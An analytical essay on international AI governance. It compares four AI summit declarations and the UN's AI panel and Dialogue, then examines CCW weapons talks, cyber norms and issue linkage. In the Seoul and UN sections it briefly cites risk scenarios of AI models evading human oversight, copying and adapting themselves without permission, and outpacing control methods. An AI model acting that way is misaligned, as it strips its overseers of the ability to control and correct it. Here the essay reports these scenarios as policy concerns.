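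Most of the bargaining ends before the leaders arrive. EU member states had to approve the EU's endorsement of the declaration for the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all of them had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February. The next day, officials circulated the text, the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), as one "to be adopted" in Paris. A year later, member states received a draft of the New Delhi declaration, the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), nine days before governments met. The final version differs from that draft only in small corrections of language.

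The New Delhi declaration still came out a day late, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Since the wording had hardly changed, India was probably still collecting names. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had said a full list of signatories would come with the text, Time reported. Governments that join late accept the text as it stands. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days (IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives the count), and New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after that summit.

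### The four declarations compared

The entries for Bletchley Park, Seoul and New Delhi come from the texts themselves, as published in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) and the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The Paris entries rely on *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Seoul produced two main texts, and the table uses the ministers' statement because it has more on safety than the leaders' declaration.

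| Summit | Who endorsed | Who stayed out | Severe risks | Testing and thresholds | What endorsers undertook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | None of the countries represented | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | Developers have a strong responsibility to test; no thresholds | To support a research network, build national policies and meet again |
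| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU, including the US | China | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Joint work on testing guidelines and on thresholds for severe risk | To aim for threshold proposals before the Paris summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and regional blocs, including China | US and UK | Safety "seems to have disappeared" from the official documents, in CSIS's view | None among the agreed actions | To launch a public-interest AI platform and a network to study effects on jobs |
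| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, later 91, including the US, China, Russia and the UK | No leading AI power | None named | No thresholds; "industry-led voluntary measures" | To work towards "shared understanding" and take note of voluntary schemes |

The governments at Bletchley Park wrote about catastrophe, but they still qualified their plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times and allowed for different national approaches. The declarations differ mostly in how precise they are.

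### Whether safety faded as the agenda widened

The table seems to support the common complaint that safety faded as hosts added other subjects, except in Seoul. The organisers there widened the agenda from safety to "safety, innovation and inclusivity", and the ministers' statement covers energy use, small businesses and education, yet it is also the most precise of the four on safety. At Bletchley Park, governments had written of possible misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. In Seoul, ministers described specific capabilities that could pose severe risks, such as a model's ability to help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or to copy and adapt itself without human permission. They also listed what an assessor might look at, including a model's safeguards and foreseeable uses.

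The Seoul promise was modest. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations "commit to work together", but in the statement ministers "plan to collaborate" on thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit. A threshold would have marked the point at which a model's risks become severe unless someone reduces them. CSIS's account of what the signatories agreed to do in Paris nine months later includes no thresholds.

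China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and it sent a delegation to the 2024 ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not join the statement (MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024)). Brazil and Ireland also joined only the 2023 text, while Mexico and New Zealand joined only the 2024 one. The Seoul statement is the most precise of the four texts and the only one without China. This fits the idea that governments give up precision to get more countries to sign, but it's a single case, and China's reasons for staying out may have had nothing to do with thresholds.

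After Seoul, the summit declarations contained less about safety. The New Delhi declaration doesn't contain the words "safety" or "risk", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. One of its sentences looks like a weaker version of a sentence from the 2023 Bletchley Park declaration. Governments said at Bletchley Park that deepening their understanding of the potential risks was "especially urgent", and in New Delhi that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important".

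The summits in Paris and New Delhi still addressed safety. The first International AI Safety Report, which the leading AI scientist Yoshua Bengio coordinated with over a hundred contributors, came out a week before the Paris summit. Side events in Paris covered the danger of losing control of advanced systems. According to CSIS, many of the companies that had made safety pledges in Seoul had kept them, but on stage they talked about their new products. In New Delhi, the digital ministers of Singapore and Malaysia discussed testing and enforcement at a side session. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records that Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, spoke there about reporting AI incidents. But no government had to endorse anything said at these events.

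Several things happened at about the same time, which makes it harder to say why the declarations changed. Britain had limited its summit to 100 people representing about 30 countries. France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, which CSIS thinks made agreement much harder. Macron also wanted to attract investment, and France announced commitments of more than €109 billion. Donald Trump had returned to the White House in January 2025.

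The G7 offers some evidence against blaming the number of participants. It has only seven members, and in 2023 it began the Hiroshima Process, which includes a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The leaders in Seoul supported that code. But *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the G7 leaders left the process out of their texts in June 2026, a month after an update to its reporting framework. They probably did so because their priorities had changed, not because the group was too large. However, France hosted both that meeting and the Paris summit, so the case does not show how much the omission reflected the host's wishes and how much it reflected those of the new American government.

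### Two refusals in Paris and two signatures in New Delhi

Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration, apparently for opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The United States declined to explain its refusal, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS cites reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

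The other governments signed the Paris declaration without the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, and the refusals dominated the news. By the measures used for the CCW report, the declaration had many signatures but poor coverage among the countries that mattered most.

A year later both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The American position on international rules had not changed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI (Brookings, *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*). He also welcomed the meetings' shift from safety to action and then to impact, though he worried that the change might be "cosmetic" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). A government with these views can still endorse a list of voluntary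 schemes, since the list does not require it to do anything.

Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its earlier explanation for not signing in Paris. The New Delhi text does not provide the clarity on global governance that Britain had wanted there, and it covers security in only a few general phrases. Even at the time of the Paris declaration, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to pinpoint what in it the government disagreed with. Britain may have cared more about whether the United States was signing than about the wording. If so, whether a host wins over one reluctant power may affect whether another signs.

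### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI by consensus, on a proposal from the United States. Leaders at the Seoul summit said the resolution had "solidified the global understanding on the need for safeguards". In July the Assembly adopted a second resolution, proposed by China, on helping poorer countries build their capacity to use AI.

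In September 2024 the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. A resolution in 2025 set up both. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions, and Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together all 193 member states, along with companies, academics and campaign groups.

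The panel presented its first report when the Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but may get clear evidence too late to act on it. It reported that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had about 15 per cent. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents could handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind.

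These findings deal more directly with danger than anything governments had endorsed in New Delhi five months earlier. But Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations, because they thought these would politicize the evidence. The choice probably protects the panel from governments that dislike its conclusions. It also left the Dialogue with no proposal from the panel that a government would have to accept or reject in public.

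The Dialogue has little power to decide anything itself. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* says the Dialogue's purpose is to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons, and "facilitate open, transparent and inclusive discussions". Delegates in Geneva held plenary sessions on the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and oversight. The United States took part only at working level, through a White House adviser who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

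Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) shows how easily a discussion can look like a decision. The Chinese state news agency's headline attributes the call to the whole conference, but the story attributes it to UN officials and unnamed participants and mentions no adopted text. The ambassadors who chaired the Dialogue, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, said that success would depend on practical implementation rather than new declarations alone.

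### When the chair writes the text

A meeting like this can end with a summary that the chairs publish in their own names. The chairs record what delegates said and where they agreed or differed, and no government has to approve the text. A state that would have blocked a negotiated text can complain that the summary is wrong or unfair, but it can't block it.

Britain used a version of this device at Bletchley Park. It published its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) alongside the agreed declaration. On the second day it issued a separate chair's statement, on testing, for a smaller group made up of ten countries, the EU and leading AI developers, but not China.

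The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is much more specific than the previous day's declaration. It says that frontier models should be tested before and after release for capabilities that threaten national security or public safety. Governments would plan to share the results, when it was safe to do so, with other countries where the company intended to release the model. Britain attributed these plans to the governments it named, so the statement is somewhere between a summary and an agreement.

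Some of its wording later became agreed text. In Britain's statement, governments recognised their "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for models developed in their countries. Six months later, the 27 countries and the EU in Seoul recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" for models that could pose severe risks. The commitment was weaker, since promoting a test is less than seeing that it happens, and it covered fewer models. But more than twice as many countries had accepted it, and the same ten countries and the EU had formally acknowledged the chair's statement in an annex to the leaders' declaration. A chair's text can evidently serve as a trial draft, at least among governments that already hold similar views.

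Without that later step, a summary is weak. A government can disown it by pointing out that it never agreed to it. The summary also doesn't give later negotiators wording that governments have already accepted, which is what Robert in den Bosch reused in the Geneva weapons talks. And it may hide how far apart governments are. If López and Tammsaar had asked all 193 states to agree to a paragraph on testing, some would have had to object openly, and the others would have learned which states objected and perhaps what they wanted in return.

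The summary suits the Dialogue best if the talks continue. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize noted that the panel has a three-year remit, while the Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. That session will coincide with a review of the Global Digital Compact. If governments want to turn anything from Geneva into agreed language, they will have to start there.

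### The charge of the lowest common denominator

Critics say that texts like these contain only what the least willing state will accept. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, urged countries not to sign the Paris declaration because it was so vague. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) notes that the New Delhi declaration, which 86 countries and two organisations backed on the day, contained no concrete commitments.

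Chatham House traces the weakness to the two leading powers. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it has no incentive to let an international agreement constrain them. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If both are right about their interests, a text that satisfies both can't require much of either.

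The organisers reply that breadth is an achievement. Indian state radio described the 88 endorsements as "a broad-based global consensus" on using AI for growth and social good (News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026)). The UN makes a similar argument for its Dialogue, where countries left out of earlier summits could speak. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues report, several participants saw Geneva as the first real chance for developing countries' governments to shape AI governance, though others found the talk abstract.

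UN officials also say they have little choice. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told a UN summit in Geneva that week that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, said there that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the present political climate. Before the Dialogue opened, Knight, who runs an American foundation, had proposed another standard in *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus*. She wanted people to judge the meeting by whether it left behind lasting ways for countries to share evidence and test AI systems. That is a reasonable test for a forum that cannot make rules, but it is too early to apply it after one two-day session.

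The critics are right about New Delhi, where the text required so little that a government hostile to global governance could endorse it. Their theory fits Paris less well. The declaration France published there was vague on safety even though the United States refused to sign it, so American resistance alone cannot explain the vagueness.

Part of the explanation may be that most governments care more about other things than about safety rules. In the six months before the Dialogue, the UN collected over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most of the other groups put safety first. Chatham House observes that many developing countries put access to computing power and data ahead of writing their own rules. In the example of the five states, a vote would have solved the problem because only A wanted a weak rule. But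 if many of the 193 UN members want access to AI more than restrictions on it, a vote in the General Assembly might produce a stronger text on capacity-building and leave the safety rules largely unchanged.

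## The case for keeping every state in and accepting a weak first text

Governments that want strict rules often accept a weak text rather than lose the states that build the technology. In November 2006 the parties to the CCW were deciding whether to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Australia's delegate would have liked negotiations, but said any agreement had to include the major producers and users "to maximize its humanitarian benefit", according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 10th Meeting* (2008). The American delegate said only the CCW could bring those states together with the defenders of humanitarian values.

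The argument doesn't depend on the motives of the United States, which had its own reason to like a forum where it had a veto. If a country with 10,000 autonomous drones agrees to test each model before using it, that may protect more civilians than a total ban among 100 countries that have no such drones.

Supporters also say that a weak text gives later negotiators something to work from. In the last week of the expert group on autonomous weapons, in September 2026, Belgium's delegate called the revised paragraphs far from perfect but acceptable, and said "the only way to build from here is up", according to the United Nations transcript. Austria accepted the draft as a minimum basis, and France said that later work could refine it. The British delegate expected the draft to start discussions among lawyers and technical experts elsewhere. Those discussions could spread a shared vocabulary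 even without a treaty.

Some critics of the text agreed that it was usable. Human Rights Watch considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty, though it complained that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on weakening it. The final version dropped references to ethics, to design and development, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also referred only to the law of war, whereas earlier drafts had covered all international law.

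Interests can also change while talks continue. A new government may take office, or a war may show that a weapon is less reliable than its makers claimed. China's position may have shifted slightly in 2026. In September it asked only for a mandate acceptable to all. In November it was among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, relaying a report in The Guardian. This evidence is weak because it is second-hand and China risked little by taking that position while Russia was blocking.

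A government that accepts a weak text can also have its objections recorded. In 2006 one delegation let a CCW decision on unexploded munitions pass, and the conference recorded that the delegation had not joined the consensus because it found the text inadequate on humanitarian grounds.

### Why the first text may also be the last

The example of the five states shows a danger in accepting a weak text. State A wants a strictness of 1, but while there is no rule it will accept anything up to 2. If the others give in and adopt a rule of 1, A has exactly what it wants and nothing more to gain from negotiating, so it will veto any increase, even to a level it would have accepted before.

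The rule can then get stronger only if A changes its mind; otherwise it stays at 1. Suppose that after some years A comes to want 2. With a rule of 1 in force, A is one step from its ideal and will accept anything up to 3. With no rule, it would have been two steps away and would have accepted up to 4. Adopting the early text therefore lowers the strongest rule A will later accept from 4 to 3, but it gives the others a rule of 1 in the meantime. That may be a good trade, especially if A only changed its mind because it had lived with the rule and kept talking to the others.

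### The CCW's protocols, 1995 to 2006

The CCW has grown in the past 30 years. In December 2001 the parties extended it to civil wars. On 28 November 2003 they adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war, meaning shells, bombs and other munitions left behind after fighting (UNODA, *CCW Protocol V on Explosive Remnants of War*). In their coverage of the November 2026 conference, RBC-Ukraine and Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* both repeat The Guardian's mistaken claim that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The claim is true only of limits on how armies may use a particular kind of weapon, which the parties last agreed in May 1996.

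The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, which states adopted in Vienna in October 1995, was a binding ban from the start. Sweden had first proposed a ban in 1973, and the Red Cross wanted it to say simply that blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The adopted text is narrower, banning the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and exempting blinding that is only a side effect. An army may therefore keep a laser that can blind people if it built the laser for another purpose, but it must take feasible precautions. The expert group's 2026 definition of autonomous weapons avoids this loophole.

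Supporters of the laser ban secured a firm duty by accepting a narrow definition, before armies depended on the weapons. This supports compromise, but the parties have never broadened the ban's wording, so it doesn't show that a weak text can be strengthened later.

The protocol on mines is better evidence that a weak text can grow stronger. The original CCW protocol dates from 1980, and the parties adopted an amended version on 3 May 1996, according to lagen.nu, a Swedish legal site. The new version requires anti-personnel mines to be detectable and applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. The duties became firmer, but the change took more than 15 years, and many governments still found them too weak. Those governments went outside the CCW to negotiate a complete ban on anti-personnel mines.

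Work on explosive remnants went much faster. According to a United Nations document that reproduces the mandates, the parties asked a group in 2001 to recommend "whether to proceed with negotiating a legally-binding instrument", and a year later told it "to negotiate an instrument". They adopted the protocol less than 12 months later, and it entered into force in November 2006, when 26 states had agreed to be bound, according to another United Nations record. Under the protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for the remnants in territory it controls and must deal with them as soon as feasible after the fighting. The duties became firmer at every step, from a study to a negotiation to a treaty, though few states were bound at first.

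The 2002 mandate on explosive remnants of war is the closest precedent for the 2026 mandate on autonomous weapons, which also leaves the legal form open. According to a UN summary record, the United States said in 2002 that the mandate did not prejudge whether the result would be legally binding. But according to a UN press release quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *CCW Meeting Embraces Talks on Explosive Remnants of War*, the parties had decided to negotiate a legally binding instrument. If the American reading was right, states can start without agreeing on legal force and still finish with a treaty. In 2002, however, they had at least agreed to "negotiate", the word that some delegations refused in 2026.

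The talks on anti-vehicle mines failed in the same forum over about the same period. The proposed rules would have required these mines to be detectable and limited how long they stayed active. The United States had been among the first to propose a protocol and still wanted one in 2006. China insisted on a balance with national security. Pakistan's delegate said that "the ingredients for consensus were not there" and that mine clearance did not require such changes to the mines. India's delegate regretted that after five years of work the parties could not even agree to open negotiations. More than 20 states promised to follow similar rules as national policy, but the CCW as a whole had only made the process longer.

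The talks on explosive remnants of war and on anti-vehicle mines both ran under the consensus rule, so the rule cannot explain why only the first succeeded. It is more likely that the outcomes differed because of what each text required of states. The explosive-remnants protocol mostly concerns what states do after a war, whereas the proposed mine rules would have limited which anti-vehicle mines they could use during one. States that relied on those mines had more to lose. Rules on autonomous weapons resemble the proposed mine rules more than the explosive-remnants protocol.

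At the same 2006 conference, the parties declined to negotiate on cluster munitions and told experts to study the subject further. The British delegate thought it important to keep up the dialogue, and the conference's president pointed out that the experts could consider any proposal, including one to negotiate. Mines Action Canada, a campaign group, predicted that these discussions would end the same way as those on anti-vehicle mines and that the next review conference would adopt no protocol. As the group predicted, the 2011 conference ended without one.

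### Voluntary norms for cyberspace

The UN has tried the gradual approach for longer in its talks on state behavior in cyberspace, which began in 1998. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms. Under one of them, a state should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, in breach of international law. The norms were voluntary, but they clarified what governments expected of each other, and the General Assembly called on all UN members to be guided by them.

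The next group, of 25 experts, ended in 2017 without a report, mainly because its members could not agree on how international law, including the right of self-defence and the law of war, applies to cyber operations. The 2015 norms remained in place, but nobody strengthened them.

In 2018 the General Assembly created two parallel groups. Russia had proposed one open to every UN member, and the United States had proposed another small group of experts. Both reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the 2015 norms. Countries that had never had a seat among the experts had now helped write a text supporting the norms, so the norms had wider backing, though they were still voluntary.

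A new open group followed and adopted its final report on 11 July 2025. Its chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, warned every delegation to expect "disappointment, displeasure, dissatisfaction", according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). He refused to reopen the draft because he thought one change would bring requests for many others. Canada "profoundly regretted" that the text did not reflect how far views on international law had converged. Tunisia, speaking for the Arab Group, objected to the loss of the separate section on international law, but both countries joined the consensus. The United States also let the report pass, but dissociated itself from paragraphs on gender and the UN's development goals.

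The 2025 agreement created a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism. It will have a yearly plenary session, two working groups and a review conference every five years, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. States put off decisions on a fund to help poorer countries and on a proposed checklist of practical steps for carrying out the norms, even though the checklist was voluntary too. They dropped proposals for oversight of commercial spyware.

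At least one modest promise led to something practical. In 2022 the group agreed in principle to set up a directory of contacts whom governments can reach about cyber incidents, and the directory opened in May 2024. But a list of contacts does little to limit a state that wants to keep its freedom of action.

Russia and the Western governments held nearly the reverse of their positions in the autonomous weapons talks. Russia wanted the report to support legally binding measures for cyberspace, while the United States, Canada and the Netherlands wanted less emphasis on developing new norms. So the opponents of binding rules on autonomous weapons do not oppose such rules on every subject.

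Russia and Iran also resisted linking the norms to the use of spyware, warning that the link might make the norms seem legally binding. In Geneva in September 2026, Türkiye similarly said that the autonomous weapons report should not become a step towards a treaty. Supporters of weak texts say openly that they hope to strengthen them, so reluctant governments have good reason to insert wording that makes this harder. This may be part of why the cyber norms have gained a permanent forum in ten years but no legal force.

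### Who gains from the delay

Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, stated the main objection at the 2026 conference: "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed to discuss AI weapons for a fourteenth year while those weapons "enable atrocities". WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed five years just to draft non-binding guidelines. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch answered that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine.

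Delay favours the countries that are deploying autonomous weapons. As their armies come to rely on these weapons, their governments will find a rule harder to accept, and manufacturers will lobby against it. In the example, A may want a rule of 1 today and no rule in five years. The CCW's history fits this concern, since its parties banned blinding lasers before armies relied on them but failed to restrict anti-vehicle mines, which armies already had.

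Defenders of the slow route can reply that a faster treaty would not bind countries that refuse to join. If Russia stays out, it can deploy the same drones whether the other states are still talking in Geneva or have signed a ban elsewhere. That is a fair point, but a rule can affect states that never accept it. WGCU notes that the United States did not ratify the landmine ban, yet over time stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles. The treaty may not have been the cause, but the example weakens the claim that a rule matters only if the leading military powers join.

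A better argument for keeping every state in is that the extra years of talks were not wasted. Human Rights Watch (2022) argued that the CCW was "incapable of producing a credible outcome" on autonomous weapons, and urged states to negotiate elsewhere by majority vote. Four years later, the organisation thought the CCW's text was good enough to start treaty negotiations. But if states had followed its advice in 2022, they might have had a treaty by then.

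### Growth or postponement

A deadline helps to explain why the talks on explosive remnants moved quickly. The parties told the group to negotiate during 2003, and it finished that November. But a deadline puts little pressure on a state that is happy to see it pass without a binding agreement. The expert group on autonomous weapons met its 2026 deadline with a report that bound nobody, and the members that opposed a treaty lost nothing.

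The legal form also matters, though governments may not have to settle it at the start. The mandate for the explosive-remnants protocol, as the United States read it, left the question open, and the protocol became binding. Governments labelled the cyber norms voluntary in 2015, and they have remained voluntary through every later agreement. A treaty seems easier to reach while the question is open than after governments have labelled the rules voluntary. The 2026 mandate keeps the question open until 2028, which is better for supporters of a treaty than the five years of work on non-binding guidelines that the United States proposed. The ozone treaties are a more hopeful precedent. They began with a general convention in 1985 and gained binding limits two years later, but trade measures and money also helped to secure consent.

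What happens if talks fail probably matters most. Suppose the five states adopt a rule of 1 that expires after five years. A would then face having no rule again, so it would accept up to 2, or up to 4 if it has come to want 2. Every state would lose one point a year if the rule lapsed, so A could not count on the others to give in first. It might still bluff, but it would no longer get its favourite outcome simply by refusing to talk.

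For autonomous weapons, the default could be a move to another forum. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to an ICRC statement that Anews quotes. The CCW parties could have agreed that the work would pass to the Assembly, where Russia has one vote and no veto, if they had no treaty text by the end of 2028. Russia would hardly have consented, but the 163 states don't need its consent to announce now that they will move in 2028 if the CCW talks fail.

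## The case for linking issues and paying for consent

In the five-state example, the others had nothing to offer A except a weaker rule. Negotiators can change that through issue-linking, which joins two or more questions in one deal so that a state that loses on one gains on another. They can also offer a side payment of money, technology or some other benefit in return for a state's consent.

Linkage has a poor reputation because governments often use it as a threat. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that in most publicized cases at the time, countries were trying to extend their bargaining or veto power from one issue to others. A government that held up the OSCE's budget because it had lost a vote elsewhere would be doing the same thing. But Tollison and Willett also argued, from the economic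 theory of exchange, that linking issues can benefit both sides, because countries with different priorities can trade concessions that neither would make for nothing.

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the issues and parties in a negotiation as things that negotiators can choose. Adding an issue can make possible a deal that everyone prefers to no deal. It can also help one side coerce the other, or prevent a deal that was within reach. Adding a party can have the same effects.

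### Two issues, then a third state

Suppose A and B are negotiating over a rule that would make AI companies report serious safety failures. The rule is worth 5 points to A, but B would lose 3 because it thinks reporting would burden its companies. A separate proposal would create a fund for computing power and training. B would gain 6 from the fund, while A would lose 2 because it would pay for most of it. If they decide by consensus on each proposal alone, B vetoes the rule and A vetoes the fund. If they put both into one text, each gains 3.

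Then C joins the talks. C would lose 1 point by reporting and get nothing from the fund, so it vetoes the package, and A and B lose 3 points each. They can win C over by giving it more than 1 point in total. The last column shows the result if A and B each give C 1 point.

| State | Rule alone | Fund alone | Rule and fund | Rule and fund, with C paid 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −2 | +3 | +2 |
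| B | −3 | +6 | +3 | +2 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The rule itself has not changed. C has the same duties as A and B, and its reward comes from somewhere else.

C has a reason to exaggerate its costs, because A and B would together give up almost 6 points rather than lose the package. C can claim that reporting would cost it 4 and ask for 5. If A and B believe it, they keep half a point each. In the earlier example a bluff halved the strictness of the rule, but here the rule stays the same and A and B pay more. The larger danger is that C asks for more than 6, which A and B would refuse, or that B sees what C got and starts to complain about its own costs.

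If A and B weakened the rule instead of paying C, only a full exemption would win C's consent. A rule half as demanding would still leave C half a point worse off, and C would veto any version that left it worse off at all. But if C were exempt, A would get no reports from C's companies. If those reports were worth 2 of A's 5 points, A would gain only 1 from the package and would have done better to pay C. If they were worth only half a point, A would gain 2.5 and would rather exempt C than pay it.

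Governments will therefore tend to pay the states whose compliance matters to them and exempt the rest. That may be sensible at first, but it leaves a gap in the rule if an exempt state later starts to build advanced models. B may also ask why its companies have duties when C's do not.

Extra parties can make a deal easier as well as harder. Sebenius shows this with the sale of a business whose future value is uncertain. Suppose it is worth 100 on average. The owner dislikes risk and would accept 90, but the only buyer dislikes it more and offers 80. In the model, if equal partners share the purchase, the total discount for risk is divided by the number of partners. Four partners as cautious as the first buyer would want a discount of 5 instead of 20, so they could offer 95. In the same way, ten governments might agree to back a compute fund of uncertain cost when none would back it alone.

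### Evidence from farm trade

The best statistical evidence on linkage comes from trade talks. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American attempts to open the farm markets of Japan and the European Union, where farmers have great political influence. She found that both were more likely to open them when the structure of the talks tied agriculture to industrial goods.

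Davis's working paper on the same question, *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (2001), covers 267 cases between 1970 and 1999, each concerning one product or product group in one negotiation. She scored linkage from 0, for talks on farm goods alone, to 3, for talks whose results governments had to accept or reject as a whole. Other things equal, moving from 0 to 3 raised the estimated chance of a major market opening by about 70 percentage points for Japan and 41 for the EU. The strongest American threats raised that chance by 38 points for Japan and had no reliable effect on the EU.

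Davis explains the result by domestic politics. When the stakes include industrial exports, exporters have a reason to lobby against the farmers. In December 1991, during the Uruguay Round of world trade talks (1986 to 1994), the head of the trade organisation proposed concluding all parts of the talks together. Japan's export association immediately endorsed the whole draft and urged the government to be more flexible on agriculture, and in 1993 Japan ended its ban on rice imports. In looser talks among Pacific countries in 1998, Japan refused even a small concession on fish, and businesses stayed largely quiet. A government that blocks an AI safety rule might face similar pressure if its own universities and companies could see that the same text would bring them computing power.

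The figures are less solid than they look because about 47 of Davis's cases came from the Uruguay Round and were not independent of each other. She gave the top score to cases from that round and to some legal disputes that covered both farm and industrial goods, but something else about the round may have helped. The previous round, in the 1970s, still offers a comparison. Schoppa notes in *Agricultural Trade* that negotiators then treated agriculture as a side issue, and that Europe refused to change its farm policy while Japan kept many of its quotas.

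The Uruguay Round is also the best example of linked talks stalling together. Disputes over agriculture deadlocked its midterm conference in 1988 and its planned final conference in 1990, which held up agreements on other subjects. Paarlberg (1997), in *Agricultural Policy Reform and the Uruguay Round*, assumed that this delayed the whole result by a year and estimated that the delay cost the world roughly $76 billion. He also argued that most of the farm reforms would have happened anyway. He attributed the American reforms of 1995 and 1996 to a change of party control in Congress and a sudden change in the grain market. For the European reforms, he gave more weight to an older dispute over oilseeds, in which the United States had threatened $1 billion in sanctions.

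If Paarlberg is right, the farm agreement had little depth, because it mostly required what governments were going to do anyway. Davis, by contrast, thinks the failure of 1990 strengthened the link, because it helped persuade European ministers that they would have to reform their farm policy. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a link persuades a reluctant government only if the others really will hold up everything else, and sometimes they have to prove it. With AI, a year spent proving it could be harmful, because the systems the rule covers would keep changing in the meantime.

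Bigger packages are also harder to negotiate. In *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, Carraro and Marchiori (2004) note that early writers on linkage warned of higher transaction costs, meaning the time, staff and information needed to reach a deal.

### The law of the sea package

Negotiators designed the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as a package deal. About 160 states negotiated it over nine years, and they agreed not to vote until they had exhausted their efforts to reach consensus. The naval powers, above all the United States and the Soviet Union, wanted free passage through straits that would fall inside other countries' waters once the territorial sea widened to 12 nautical miles. Coastal states wanted control of the fish and oil up to 200 miles from their shores. Poorer countries wanted a share in the metals of the deep seabed, which the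 General Assembly had declared the common heritage of mankind.

The convention gave each group much of what it wanted. It also barred reservations except where it expressly allowed them, so a state could not accept free passage through the straits and reject the seabed rules. Many of its duties were demanding. For instance, states accepted compulsory procedures, which governments usually avoid, for settling many of their disputes.

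The seabed part contained a large side payment to poorer countries. A company that wanted to mine had to propose two sites of similar value, and an international authority would keep one of them for its own mining enterprise or for developing countries. The company could also be required to sell its technology to the enterprise, which rich states would help finance. The convention also limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

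Ronald Reagan's government objected to these terms and insisted on a vote. On 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the text by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against, and Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained.

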